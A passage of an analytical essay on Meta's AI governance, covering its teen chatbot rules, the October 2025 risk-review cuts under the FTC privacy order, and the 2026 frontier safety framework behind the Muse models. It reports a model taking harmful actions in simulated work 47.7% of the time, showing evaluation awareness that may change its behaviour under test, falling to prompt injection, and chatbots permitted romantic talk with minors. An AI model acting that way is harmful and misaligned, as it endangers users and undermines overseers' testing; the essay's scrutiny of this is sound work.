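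Stone's point and the state's main complaint could both be true. Zuckerberg could have opposed explicit material for younger teenagers and still wanted looser rules for everything else. The content standards roughly matched that position, since they allowed romance with minors but limited sexual descriptions of children under 13. The similarity doesn't prove that the drafters were following his instructions, but it makes the passages harder to see as a random mistake. It also fits what two current or former employees told Horwitz, which was that in 2024 Zuckerberg had scolded product managers for moving too cautiously and complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. Meta did not comment on that account.

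Meta has since changed its approach to parental controls. Shortly before the filing became public, it suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters worldwide while it built a version with the controls it had promised the previous October. Teenagers could still use the Meta AI assistant. In April 2026, Meta announced that parents would be able to see what their children discussed with its AI, according to Expansión's *Meta cambia los permisos parentales* (2026).

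New Mexico won its case in late March 2026, and the jury's verdict cost Meta $375 million. Duffy (2026) explains in *Meta is accused of enabling child sexual exploitation* that the jury had to decide whether Meta had willfully misled people about the safety of its platforms or knowingly designed them to harm young people. The jury was not asked who had approved the chatbot rules.

### Why several approvals can fail together

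Extra reviewers help most when they make different mistakes. If four reviewers each have a 20% chance of missing a harmful passage, and their mistakes are independent, all four will miss it only 0.16% of the time. But if they all skip the examples, or each assumes that another department has checked them, a passage that gets past one will probably get past the rest. The chance that all four miss it then stays close to 20%, and a fifth reviewer with the same habits would hardly reduce it.

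Reviewers can also approve a passage because they are answering a narrower question than outsiders assume. Evelyn Douek, who studies online speech regulation at Stanford Law School, told Reuters that a platform producing troubling material itself is different from a platform letting a user post it. She considered the difference clear morally and technically, but said that "legally we don't have the answers yet". A lawyer's approval of the standards may therefore have meant only that no law clearly prohibited them.

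More reviewers don't help if they see the problem but think the decision has already been made above them. The New Mexico messages show that Meta had specialists who recognized some of the dangers in early 2024, but those specialists lacked the power to insist on parental controls.

The number of people involved in a review is therefore a poor measure of its quality. Meta's lawyer Kevin Huff told the New Mexico jury that 40,000 people at the company were responsible for making Facebook and Instagram safe. That may be true, but to judge the reviews, a reader would also need to know how many of those people could stop a product and what happened when they tried.

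The human reviewers' failure in this case doesn't show that software would have done better. A language model told to search the standards for sexual content involving children might well have flagged the passages within minutes. But a system that only applied Meta's written rules, as the company described its automated product reviews, would have allowed the same conversations, because people had written the rules to permit them. A fair comparison would give human and automated reviewers the same draft rules, some with known faults, and count how many faults each caught and how often someone with authority acted on the warning.

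## The October 2025 cuts to risk staff and the federal privacy order

On 22 October 2025 Meta told staff in its risk organization that it was cutting jobs because technology could now handle many routine decisions. Most of those losing their jobs reviewed products for privacy or integrity risks. An FTC order requires Meta to review privacy risks, so the cuts raise the question of how much of that review Meta may leave to software.

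### Protti's memo

Michel Protti, the head of Risk Review, wrote the memo, which Business Insider obtained. According to *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* (Shibu, 2025), he said Meta was replacing "bespoke, manual reviews" with a more consistent and automated process. He claimed that this had made compliance more accurate and reliable, and that Meta no longer needed "as many roles in some areas as we once did".

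Protti also mentioned progress on "more global technical controls", Wilkins reports in *Meta Tells Employees Their Jobs Are Being Automated*. Protti presumably meant protections that apply across many products. For example, if a storage system deletes all location data after 90 days, reviewers don't have to ask every team how long it keeps that data.

Secondary accounts disagree about the date of the cuts. Shibu places them on Thursday 23 October, the day Business Insider published its story, while Wilkins and GRC Report's *Meta Cuts Roles in Risk Division as Automation Expands Across Workforce* say Protti told staff on Wednesday, the 22nd. CPO Magazine's *Meta Announces New Layoff of Privacy Compliance Employees* dates the memo to 29 October, but Business Insider had quoted it six days earlier. The 29th was also a Wednesday, which may explain the mistake.

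The cuts affected the Product Risk Program Manager, Shared Services, and Global Security & Privacy teams. Meta merged Global Security & Privacy with its regulatory readiness work and the data protection officer's team to form a group called Regulatory Compliance Programs. According to GRC Report, Meta would also consolidate some responsibilities in London.

Protti gave no number. The New York Times put the number of jobs affected at more than 100, according to The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025). In CPO Magazine's summary of the Times report, the figure includes people whom Meta moved to other jobs, so fewer than 100 may have left the company. The accounts also don't say how many people worked in the risk organization before the cuts, so it's hard to judge how serious the loss was.

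People would still review anything of "high or novel risk", much as Meta had said that summer. The Week also cites reports that executives were frustrated with the risk team for slowing product development. Meta's spokesman, Thomas Richards, told Business Insider that the changes would help the company "innovate faster while maintaining high compliance standards".

### The 600 jobs at Meta Superintelligence Labs

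On the same Wednesday, Meta told roughly 600 employees of Meta Superintelligence Labs that they were losing their jobs, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Cutting Roughly 600 AI Jobs as Company Aims to Move Faster* (2025). The division's head, chief AI officer Alexandr Wang, announced these cuts in his own memo. Around 3,000 people remained, so the division lost about one employee in six.

Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* left open whether the 100 risk jobs were part of the 600. They almost certainly were not, because the two memos came from different executives and named different teams.

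It is less clear whether the 600 included any safety staff. The cuts fell mainly on AI infrastructure, the research lab FAIR and several product-oriented roles, according to TechObserver.in, which saw Wang's memo. Bloomberg reported that Meta spared TBD Lab, a new group that includes many of the company's highly paid recent hires. None of these accounts mentions a safety team among those cut. But the categories are broad, and FAIR's researchers had run the limited safety tests on the first LLaMA, so the 600 may have included some people who did safety work.

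There is little evidence that the October cuts weakened the model risk assessment. CPO Magazine says that Meta cut AI safety staff, but it places them in the risk division, and the other accounts don't support its claim. The claim may have come from the fact that Risk Review covers some rules for AI features in Meta's products.

Wang wrote that with a smaller team, "fewer conversations will be required to make a decision". That might help a division with too many meetings, but it could also give colleagues fewer chances to object to a release, even if every safety specialist kept their job.

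### What the FTC orders require

The FTC's *Decision and Order* (2012) required Facebook to run a privacy program that addressed the risks of new and existing products. An outside professional had to assess the program every two years. Facebook had to consider privacy in product design, but it did not have to review each product before launch.

In 2019 the US government accused Facebook of violating that order, in part by failing to maintain an adequate privacy program. Facebook settled for a record $5 billion and agreed to stricter terms. A federal judge approved the settlement in April 2020, and four days later the FTC issued the new terms in its *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020). The new order lasts at least 20 years from its date of issue, until at least April 2040, though many accounts call it the 2019 order and say it expires in 2039.

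| | 2012 order | 2020 order |
|---|---|---|
| Review before launch | None for individual products | Every new or modified product, service or practice, where it involves users' information |
| Written record | The privacy program as a whole | Each review decision, with a fuller report if the risk is material |
| Certification by the chief executive | None | Every quarter for the privacy program, every year for the whole order |
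| Outside assessment | Every two years | Every two years, plus quarterly meetings with a board committee |

Under the 2020 order, a privacy review must assess the risks to users' information and the safeguards against those risks. It must also assess whether Meta tells users enough and, where necessary, gets their consent. Meta must record the outcome, such as approval, approval with conditions or rejection.

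If a product presents a "material risk" to users' information, Meta must also write a Privacy Review Statement. The order's examples include completely new products, products directed to minors, and products that involve health, financial or biometric data. In each statement, Meta must describe what it will collect, how it will inform users, the risks, and the existing safeguards. It must also list any other safeguards it knew of and explain why it rejected each one.

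The compliance officers send these statements to the outside assessor every quarter, along with a list of all the privacy decisions. At 1,800 reviews a month, the list could have about 5,400 entries. Zuckerberg receives the same report, but he has to review only the summary of the statements for his certification.

Each quarter, Zuckerberg and the compliance officers certify to the FTC that the privacy program complies in all material respects and that they know of no serious violation they haven't corrected or disclosed. One of these officers must be the chief privacy officer for product, a post Protti took up as part of the settlement, according to Radical Compliance. Protti, who announced the cuts, must therefore also vouch for the program that remains. Anyone who certifies falsely faces civil and criminal penalties, the commission's majority said when the FTC (2019) announced the settlement.

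However, Zuckerberg may rely on his own knowledge, the summaries, and assurances from knowledgeable staff. If an automated review misses a risk, the summaries won't include it, and he could honestly sign a certification that is wrong.

The assessor is supposed to check Meta's privacy program independently. Meta chooses the assessor, but the FTC and a committee of independent directors must both approve the choice. The assessor tests how well each part of the program works, identifies gaps and cites specific evidence, which can include interviews and sampled decisions. No finding may rely primarily on what Meta's managers assert. The committee meets the assessor every quarter without management present.

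All of this concerns users' information. The order uses "integrity" to mean protecting data against corruption or falsification, so it gives little protection to Meta's integrity reviews, which deal with abuse. It also doesn't cover tests of whether a model could help build a weapon. For a companion chatbot aimed at teenagers, Meta would have to write a statement about the data the chatbot collected, but not about whether the chatbot should flirt with them.

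### Does the order require a human reviewer?

The order does not require a person to carry out the privacy review before a launch. It assigns some duties to people, including the chief executive, the compliance officers, the assessor and the independent directors. But it sets no minimum number of reviewers, so the October cuts did not by themselves violate it.

The order uses the phrase "manual reviews" once, in a passage on outside developers. Meta must monitor whether their apps follow its terms, using measures that include "ongoing manual reviews and automated scans". The drafters evidently could have required manual work in the rules on Meta's own products too, but they did not. The order also requires Meta to adjust its program in light of "new or more efficient technological or operational methods" of controlling risks, and Meta could cite this requirement in defence of automation.

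The order's text still limits what Meta can automate. A review has to assess risks, and software that only matches questionnaire answers to a list of rules may not do that. In the earlier photo example, the engineers don't realize that their feature uses location data. The automated system would approve the feature and record the decision, so the paperwork would look complete. But if the feature materially changed how Meta used people's locations, the company should have written a Privacy Review Statement, and nobody would have known to write one.

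Meta's category of "low-risk" updates also has to be consistent with the order's category of material risk. A small change to a product for teenagers might count as low-risk under Meta's rules, but the order gives products directed to minors as an example of material risk. Software could draft the statement for such a product, but it would be harder to use software to produce a truthful explanation of why Meta rejected a safeguard unless someone at the company had actually considered that safeguard.

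Whether automated reviews comply with the order therefore depends mostly on how well they work. The order requires Meta to test its safeguards at least once a year and to re-evaluate the program after any material change to its operations, which would probably include replacing much of the manual review process.

### The argument over the cuts

Radical Compliance, a blog for compliance professionals, made a better case for the cuts than Meta did. It noted that the quoted parts of the memo mention automation but not AI, and suggested that Meta's compliance program might simply have matured. The company had hired heavily in the early 2020s, bought 11 businesses in 2021 and 2022, and nearly doubled its revenue between 2020 and 2024. Teams in a company growing that fast could end up answering the same privacy question differently. Standard rules would fix that, and Meta would need fewer people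 to repeat the answers.

Consistent review matters for privacy because users rarely know which team built a feature. If one reviewer lets a product keep search histories for a month and another allows a year, at least one of them probably made a poor decision.

The remaining staff could have more time for the hard cases, even after the cuts. Suppose, with invented staff numbers, that 300 people shared the 1,800 monthly reviews, or six each. If software took over 90% of the reviews and 100 people left, the other 200 would share 180 reviews, or fewer than one each. Protti made a similar argument when he wrote that technology was freeing teams for "the most complex and high-impact challenges".

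But in this example 1,620 projects a month would go ahead without a specialist reviewing them first, and any of them could carry an unfamiliar risk. The remaining experts can spend a whole week on a case the system sends them, but that doesn't help with a case it wrongly clears unless an audit happens to catch it.

Experts may also learn to recognize an odd project by reviewing hundreds of ordinary ones. If new reviewers see only audit samples and hard cases, they may take longer to develop that judgement. The loss would be hard to measure, and Meta might not notice it for years.

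Wilkins argued that AI was too unreliable for the job. One of his examples was a customer who tricked a car dealership's chatbot into selling him a new Chevy Tahoe for a dollar. The comparison is partly unfair because much of Meta's system may be fixed rules rather than a chatbot. But a product team with a launch date, like that customer, has a reason to describe its project in whatever way gets the easiest answer.

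According to CPO Magazine, Sherman, the deputy chief privacy officer, wrote on LinkedIn in June 2025 that a new automated tool would reduce the time experts had to spend on decisions. Four months later, Meta used at least some of that time to employ fewer reviewers instead of using all of it for more careful reviews. That is a normal business decision, but it weakens the claim that automation was mainly meant to help experts concentrate on difficult work.

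### Developments in 2026

Meta made much larger cuts the following spring. On 20 May 2026 it confirmed that it had notified the roughly 8,000 employees it was laying off, or 10% of its workforce, according to NPR's *Meta slashes 8,000 jobs as it pivots towards AI* (2026). It was also moving 7,000 people into new roles. Fox Business' *Meta shifts 7,000 workers into AI roles as layoffs, manager cuts loom* describes a memo in which Janelle Gale, the chief people officer, announced fewer layers of management and smaller teams.

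These accounts include no figures for risk or compliance staff. A cut of this size could easily have affected them, but Meta may have protected them because of its legal duties, or its October cuts may already have achieved the reductions it wanted.

Meta had considered larger cuts. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Meta wanted to reduce teams by 60% because of AI* quotes a Reuters investigation into Project OT, a plan to shrink many teams by 60% through layoffs and transfers. The planners assumed AI would let the smaller teams work as well as before, which is close to what Protti had claimed for his own organization. In May Meta said it expected no more "company-wide" layoffs that year, according to Engadget's *Meta has reportedly laid off 8,000 employees*. That would not rule out another cut to a single division, like the one in October 2025.

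The FTC had tried to change the order before Meta expanded automated reviews. Under its previous chair, Lina Khan, it asked Meta to show why the agency should not modify the terms, and it drafted a replacement, the *Proposed Decision and Order*. The FTC's case page, *In the Matter of Facebook, Inc* (2025), lists a January 2025 decision on whether the agency had the authority to modify the order. That dispute began too early to be a response to the October cuts, and press accounts of the cuts mention no reaction from the FTC or the assessor.

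The existing order already lets the FTC investigate the automated process. The agency can request the quarterly reports, demand sworn answers within 14 days and interview any employee who agrees to talk.

The assessor also has to examine the change. When Meta revises a safeguard partway through a two-year assessment period, the assessor must judge the new version separately for the time it was in use. The period that includes the October cuts should end between about October 2026 and April 2027, depending on how quickly Meta set up its program in 2020. The assessor then has 60 days to finish the report. It goes to the FTC, but the order doesn't require anyone to publish it.

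## Muse Spark and the two named decision-makers

The FTC order makes particular officers answerable for Meta's privacy program. Meta did something similar for its frontier models in April 2026, when it rewrote its safety framework as the Advanced AI Scaling Framework and gave release authority to the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. The 2025 version had left that authority with an unnamed leadership team. Meta dates the new framework to 7 April, and it launched Muse Spark the next day.

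### What each officer does

Meta kept the three stages of the 2025 procedure but gave the officers two decisions in it. First, the Chief AI Officer and the Director assign a risk level based on tests of the model, typically run without its safeguards. That level determines what security and safeguards the model needs. Staff then add the safeguards, try to defeat them and assess the remaining risk. After the research or product teams review that assessment, the Chief AI Officer or the Director asks for more tests, requires more safeguards or approves the deployment.

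The Director runs the risk assessment from start to finish and is responsible for the preparedness reports, framework updates and reports on the risks of models that Meta uses internally. The Chief AI Officer supervises the Director, oversees the whole process and must make sure the Director has enough money, staff and computing power to do it well.

The promise to give testers computing power matters because testing a large model thoroughly can take many runs on chips that the division could otherwise use to train its next model. If the testers get too few chips, the Director has to raise the shortage with the executive who also wants the next model trained.

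Meta keeps its testers and trainers partly separate by withholding some tests from the teams that train the model, so they can't tune it to pass those tests.

### Can the Director approve a launch alone?

The framework is inconsistent about who can approve a deployment. Section 2.1.3 lets either the Chief AI Officer or the Director approve one. Section 2.3 makes the Director responsible for deployments, but "with the approval of the Chief AI Officer". The difference matters only if the Director wants to launch and the Chief AI Officer doesn't.

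| Who favours the launch | Under section 2.1.3 | Under section 2.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both officers | Launch | Launch |
| Only the Chief AI Officer | Launch | Probably launch, since he supervises the Director |
| Only the Director | Launch | No launch |

Meta may have meant that the Director can approve small updates while the Chief AI Officer handles the big releases. That division would be sensible, but it isn't in the text.

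The disagreement in the middle row is the one that would worry safety researchers, and the Director probably loses it under both sections. Suppose testers can still get past a model's safeguards once in every 20 attempts, and the Director wants another month to fix this. If the Chief AI Officer thinks the rate is low enough, he can approve the model over the Director's objection.

The Director has more power over the initial risk rating than over deployment. Both officers assign the risk level before safeguards, so the Director could refuse to call a dangerous model moderate. A high rating would oblige Meta to add safeguards and show that they work. The framework has no rule for breaking a deadlock. It requires both officers only for this first rating, and either one can make the later decision to deploy, which depends on the residual risk.

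### Who holds the two posts

Zuckerberg made Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, chief AI officer in 2025, according to McKay's *Meta Goes All-In on ‘Superintelligence’*. Wang still had the title that October, when he announced the 600 job cuts at Meta Superintelligence Labs. In its headline on the April 2026 launch, Axios called Muse Spark the first AI model under Wang. He was therefore almost certainly the chief AI officer who made the Muse Spark decisions, and he probably still holds the post.

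The Director is harder to identify. Meta refers to both officers only by title in the framework and in the governance sections of its Muse Spark reports. The April report lists Summer Yue as its contact and the July report on version 1.1 lists Nathaniel Li, both without job titles. A contact for questions about a technical report isn't necessarily the person who approved the model, so calling either of them the Director would be a guess.

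Wang has an obvious conflict of interest because he leads the division that builds the models and decides whether they are safe enough to release. Meta had paid $14.3 billion for 49% of his company, McKay reports, and his team had spent nine months rebuilding Meta's AI systems before Muse Spark. He would have needed unusual detachment to tell Zuckerberg that the team's first model should be delayed.

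Giving him the decision still has advantages. As head of the division, he understands the model and can order engineers to fix it, which an outside reviewer can't. It's also clear who was responsible if something goes wrong, which was not true of the leadership team in 2025. But Meta could have had these advantages while also requiring the Director's consent or letting the Director take a dispute to the board.

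The framework gives the chief executive no role in approving a model. But Zuckerberg settled the arguments over Llama, and McKay writes that Meta's AI units report directly to him. He could presumably still overrule either officer, or make clear what he wanted before they decided.

### Complaints and company-wide reviews

When Meta published the framework, it was developing a procedure for employees to report breaches anonymously and with protection from retaliation. All reports would go to both officers and to Meta's internal governance function, a compliance team.

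Telling the officers about a skipped test makes sense because they can order staff to run it, but it makes less sense if the complaint is about one of them. If a tester complained that the Chief AI Officer had approved a model before a required test was finished, the officer would receive the complaint and, in a small team, might guess who had written it. The governance team would receive it too, which gives the tester some protection, but Meta did not give that team explicit power to overrule him.

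The governance team also periodically reviews Meta's risk management, and the board of directors oversees product and regulatory compliance. Meta calls this arrangement "Lines of Defense", after a common model in corporate risk management. In that model, the people who create a risk usually manage it first, a separate compliance team checks their work, and internal auditors check both. Periodic reviews can reveal bad habits, but they are unlikely to catch a bad decision in the week before a launch.

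In the same passage, Meta relies on its mandatory company-wide review of new launches, which is almost certainly Risk Review. By April 2026, AI was making the first pass in most of those reviews, and under the 2025 plan, product teams verified their own compliance. Meta therefore counts a largely automated process among the checks that support its framework.

A new frontier model would presumably still go to human specialists, because Meta reserves novel cases for them. Changes to a product after launch are more worrying. Under the framework, new tools can make a model so much more capable that it needs another preparedness report, while a model with only minor changes keeps its old risk level.

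Suppose a product team gives Meta AI a tool for analysing DNA and describes it in the questionnaire as an aid for biology students. If the questionnaire doesn't cover biological risk, the project might get an instant decision, and the Director might not hear about it. Meta may have an internal rule that sends such cases to the Director's staff, but the framework doesn't describe one.

### What changed from the 2025 framework

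According to its change log, Meta also replaced "uniquely enable" with "substantially contribute to" as the main standard for judging how dangerous a model is. The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, had complained that it was unclear how to interpret "uniquely". It had also criticized the 2025 framework for covering only misuse by people and neglecting AI agents. Meta has since added loss of control as a risk.

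A model now contributes substantially to an outcome if it is "a material factor" in it. It uniquely enables the outcome if it is "an essential controlling factor". These definitions are still loose, but "a material factor" is clearly the lower standard.

| Risk level | How a model reaches it in 2026 | Measure in 2025 | Measure in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Further development could substantially contribute to a threat scenario, or deployment could uniquely enable one and Meta can't mitigate the risk | Stop development | Develop with mitigations |
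| High | Deployment could substantially contribute to a threat scenario | Do not release | Deploy with mitigations |
| Moderate or lower | The model has relevant capabilities but could not substantially contribute | Release | Deploy |

The new measures sound weaker, especially at the critical level, where they no longer include the word "stop". Tom's Guide's *Meta acknowledges 'critical risk' AI systems that are too dangerous to develop* had reported the 2025 commitment as a promise to stop development altogether.

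For high-risk models, the change is mostly in wording. The 2025 rule barred release only until safeguards had reduced the risk to moderate, and Meta still has to meet that condition before it deploys a model.

The new framework is stricter in one respect at the critical level, which concerns unfinished models. These can be dangerous if, for example, someone steals their weights during training. In 2025, an unfinished model counted as critical only if it uniquely enabled an attack. Now a substantial contribution is enough, so Meta has to act sooner.

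The new framework is less clear than the 2025 version about when Meta must stop developing a model. Under the 2025 version, Meta would have had to stop if no safeguard could make the model safe. The main text of the new framework has the same effect, because it lets Meta continue only if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower. But an officer who wanted to continue could cite the table of risk levels, which allows development if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels" and doesn't define what is acceptable.

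Meta still acknowledges that very few people could have access to such a model's weights, and that this restriction is "functionally incompatible" with active development. It's hard to see how staff could then develop it with mitigations.

### The decision to launch Muse Spark

Under the new framework, a model counts as frontier AI if Meta used at least 10^26 arithmetic operations to train it, or if it is likely to surpass existing models in a dangerous area. Meta placed Muse Spark under the framework because of its capabilities. According to Fortune (2026), the company claimed that its new methods could match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the computing power. If training keeps requiring less computing power, a rule based only on that measure could miss a dangerous model.

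The chemical and biological tests gave the officers good reason to be cautious. Muse Spark correctly answered 88.4% of one set of multiple-choice questions about biology that could be misused, while human experts had scored about 60% on some of the same questions. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* states that testers couldn't rule out a substantial contribution to an attack if Meta released the model without safeguards, which was enough for a high risk rating.

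These tests also show why the change of wording matters. Meta compared Muse Spark with three open-weight models, which it did not name, on tasks that tend to hold attackers back. One of them scored slightly higher than Muse Spark on biological threats (56.3 points to 50.0), and the two tied at 92.0 on carrying out an operation. Someone deciding whether Muse Spark uniquely enabled an attack could have cited that model as a reason to say no, but it is harder to use a rival's score to argue that Muse Spark would not be a material factor.

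Meta then added safeguards. The assistant refuses dangerous requests, and other systems monitor for people who keep trying or whose questions form a suspicious pattern over time. With these safeguards, Meta rated the risk moderate or lower.

The framework's example of an acceptable result is an assistant that refuses or safely answers at least 80% of the prompts in BioTIER, a set of questions whose answers could help with biological weapons. Meta AI running Muse Spark scored 98%. When someone uses typical tricks to get around the refusals, the example requires only 40%, so an assistant could give unsafe answers to up to 60% of the prompts and still pass.

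Muse Spark came much closer to the limit on another test. In simulated work situations, it took harmful actions 47.7% of the time, compared with 0% for two of its main competitors, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The framework gives 50% as an example of the maximum, but this limit applies only to models that reach certain levels of capability, and Muse Spark may not have reached them.

Still, Meta published the limit one day before it launched the model, when it very likely knew the score. The Director's staff may have chosen 50% long before the test, but outsiders can't tell. The limit is also oddly generous for a test on which two rivals scored zero.

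The officers also had to decide how far to trust the results. Apollo Research, the outside tester, found the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had seen, meaning that the model often wrote that it might be under test. A model that behaves well only when tested would make its developer overconfident. Meta's staff followed up and found that this awareness affected the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations. Meta says none of the three concerned dangerous capabilities or affected the launch decision. That is reassuring, but the same teams ran the follow-up and wrote the report.

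Meta identifies the Chief AI Officer and the Director as key decision-makers on Muse Spark's risk levels. It doesn't say in its account of governance which of them approved the launch, so the case doesn't resolve the conflict between the framework's two approval rules.

Meta lists three results of the officers' consultations with the legal, policy, risk and compliance departments. Everyone agreed on how widely to deploy the model, the safeguards met legal and policy requirements, and the risk levels received a "sign-off". It is unclear whether the departments signed off or only the officers did. If the departments had to sign off, they had a kind of veto that the framework doesn't give them.

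Meta also did less testing because it was releasing the model only inside its own products. It considered how Muse Spark might help people make known weapons, but postponed a full assessment of whether the model could help expert groups develop new biological weapons. Meta promised to do that assessment when a future deployment made it necessary.

Before the model's general release, Meta gave early versions to a small percentage of people using its products, after a preliminary assessment and with the chemical and biological safeguards switched on. The framework allows this. In an app with 500 million users, even a 1% trial would reach 5 million people. In the passage on this early rollout, Meta didn't say how many people were included or what it found. It promised to report any relevant incidents from such rollouts of future models.

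### Twenty days without the report

When Meta launched Muse Spark on 8 April, it promised that its new reports would explain its deployment decisions and describe where its tests had fallen short. Its report on Muse Spark is dated 28 April, so people could use the model for almost three weeks before they could read that explanation.

This doesn't clearly break the framework, in which Meta promises to publish a report "in a timely manner in connection with the deployment" but doesn't specify a number of days. Twenty days could count as timely for such a long document, and staff may have needed part of that time to remove details that would help an attacker.

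But the officers must have had the main results before they approved the launch. Meta could have published a short summary that day, with the high rating before safeguards and the reasons for lowering it afterwards, and added the details later. Because the full report came out after the launch, outside experts could have flagged a serious mistake in it only once the model was in wide use.

### The later Muse releases

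Meta's disclosures about who approved its models became thinner after April.

| Release in 2026 | Decision-makers | Safety document |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark, 8 April | Both officers, on the risk levels | Full report dated 28 April |
| Muse Spark Contemplating, June | Both officers, among others | Shorter report dated 3 June |
| Muse Spark 1.1, July | Neither officer named in the governance section | Evaluation report dated 9 July |
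| Muse Glimmer, 10 August | Unclear | Unclear |
| Muse Spark 1.3, 2 September | Unclear | Evaluation report |
| Muse Wonder, 12 October | Unclear | Model card at launch, full report promised |

Muse Spark Contemplating uses several AI agents and more computation to work on a hard question. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026) again names the two officers and the departments they consulted for Muse Spark. Meta repeated only some of the earlier tests and kept the same risk levels and safeguards.

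Meta did not repeat the tests in which a model carries out cyberattacks using software tools. The staff reasoned that users could reach Contemplating only through a chat window, without the necessary tools, and that extra reasoning wouldn't add much to what Muse Spark could do with such tools. The lack of tools is a good reason for now, but Meta would need to test the judgement about extra reasoning properly if it ever gave the model tools.

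Version 1.1 was a bigger step because Meta also offered it to outside developers, who could connect it to their own software. It was also much better at hacking. Its first-attempt success rate on Cybench, a set of security challenges, was 92.9%, up from 65.4% for the original Muse Spark. Meta decided it could no longer rule out a high cyber risk before safeguards, but again rated the risk remaining after safeguards as moderate or lower.

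Whoever made the decision chose the more cautious cyber rating, although Meta could have argued for a lower one because the model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks on two harder benchmarks. The model's rate of harmful actions in the simulated work situations also fell from 47.7%, close to the 50% limit, to 1.1%.

The governance section of the report on version 1.1 is a single paragraph that refers to "oversight and decision-making processes" and names neither officer. The two may have done what they did in April. But this was the first Muse model that Meta rated high risk in two areas before safeguards, so their approval mattered more than for any earlier release.

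Meta could also have done its postponed assessment of new biological weapons when it gave developers access. In its summary of the chemical and biological results, Meta kept the high rating for the two kinds of outcome it had assessed in April, which involve known weapons, but gave no separate rating for new ones.

Muse Glimmer again raised the problem of irreversible release. Meta published the model's weights on 10 August, according to the Hindustan Times' *Meta's newest open-weight AI model 'Muse Glimmer' launched* (2026). It is unclear who approved the release or whether Meta published a preparedness report on the model.

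The framework's requirements for Glimmer depended on how capable it was. If it was at least as advanced as Muse Spark in a dangerous area, it counted as frontier AI, because Meta had already rated Muse Spark high risk before safeguards. Meta would then have had to publish a report and test the safeguards against people who retrain the model, a threat it had excluded for Muse Spark. If Glimmer was weaker than that and used less computing power than the threshold, the framework may not have applied. Someone at Meta had to decide whether Glimmer counted as frontier AI, and that decision could have mattered as much as the approval.

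Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 on 2 September. Tenten's *Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 75.4* (2026) cites a Meta evaluation report, but the article is about the model's coding scores, not who approved it. Under the framework, a minor update keeps the risk level of the model it is based on, so the officers may not have needed to assign a new one.

Two weeks later, when some people in the industry were calling for a general slowdown in AI development, Zuckerberg implied that it wasn't necessary. He pointed out that Meta had delayed the launch of a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

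Vishal Shah, Meta's vice president of AI products, may have been describing this delay when he explained why a release planned for April came later. The news site Forkast reports that Meta wanted to improve the security of the product, a paid assistant that asks for access to users' bank accounts and health records.

If so, the April test results may explain why. Attackers can hide instructions in the e-mails and web pages that an assistant reads, which is called prompt injection. On one benchmark, such attacks succeeded against Muse Spark 11.7% of the time, compared with 3% or less for its three main competitors. Meta did not consider this a problem for Meta AI in April because the assistant could not yet act through users' other accounts, but it would have been a serious problem for an assistant with access to a bank account. By version 1.1, the rate had fallen to 0.7%.

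The delay is the best sign so far that safety concerns can hold up a Muse launch. It is weaker evidence that the framework works, because neither executive is reported to have credited the two officers with the delay. Shah is a product executive, and the security of bank details sounds more like a matter for Risk Review than for catastrophic risk assessment.

On 12 October Meta released Muse Wonder, built on a larger base model than Muse Spark's. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) describes the model as part of the company's most capable series yet and available to developers immediately. In the model card, as before, Meta could not rule out a high chemical and biological risk without safeguards and rated the risk moderate or lower with them, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf*. The full safety report was to follow "soon",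 so Meta had again launched a model before publishing its complete reasons.

The framework may have changed too. Meta's *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026) refers to a "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework", a title the company did not use in April. If this is a new version and not just a new name, the two officers may no longer have the powers Meta gave them six months earlier.

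## Can outsiders tell whether Meta follows its framework?

In April 2026, Meta promised that its new preparedness reports would "show how we are meeting" the framework's standards. But the teams that test the models also write the reports, and critics doubt that Meta still has reviewers strong enough to make it keep its commitments.

### The critics' argument

Critics often argue that Meta's treatment of its reviewers suggests it is less likely to keep its promises about its most dangerous models. They point out that Meta dispersed its Responsible AI team in 2023, began automating product reviews in 2025, and later that year cut jobs among the people who did those reviews.

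The breakup of Meta's Responsible AI team is weak evidence about whether Meta follows its framework. There is little sign that the team checked models for catastrophic risk, and Meta's published tests for weapons and hacking became more thorough after the breakup. The team also couldn't have enforced the framework, because Meta only adopted it 15 months later.

The breakup may still have done indirect harm, because people who are used to objecting can make it easier for their colleagues to object, even on subjects they know little about. Outsiders can hardly measure such an effect on Meta's culture.

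The argument also depends on automated reviews affecting decisions about frontier models. The framework assigns those decisions to two officers, and nothing in it assigns them to software. Meta writes that findings at any stage may go to a "centralized review process" involving senior decision-makers, but doesn't explain whether this is Risk Review or a separate process. Automation is more likely to matter after a launch, when a product team might, without telling the Director's staff, add a tool that makes a model more dangerous.

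The worry about reporting lines is better founded, because the Chief AI Officer leads the division that builds the models and also supervises the Director of Alignment and Risk. The two officers rated Muse Spark high risk before safeguards, but Meta still launched it. A case in which the Director wanted a delay and the Chief AI Officer did not would be a better test, but no such case is public.

Even if all these claims were true, they would mainly be reasons to expect bad decisions rather than breaches of the framework. If the Chief AI Officer approved a model over the Director's objection, Meta would still have followed one of the framework's two approval rules. Critics of that decision would be objecting to the framework itself, which gives one executive so much power. Launching a frontier model before anyone had assigned it a risk level, for example, would be a breach.

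Weak reviewers make breaches more likely in one way. If nobody independent is watching, a skipped step is less likely to be discovered, so the company has less reason to follow it.

### Which promises can outsiders check?

The table covers the main governance promises in Meta's April 2026 framework, which Meta may since have replaced. A promise is verifiable if public records could show whether Meta kept it, partly verifiable if some evidence is public but Meta controls access to a key fact, and not verifiable if only insiders could know.

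| Promise | Who carries it out | Record that would show it | From outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assign a risk level before safeguards | Chief AI Officer and Director | A report with the level, the evidence and who set it | Partly verifiable |
| Deploy a high-risk model only once safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower | Testers assess the safeguards and an officer approves | Test results with safeguards on, in enough detail to repeat them | Partly verifiable |
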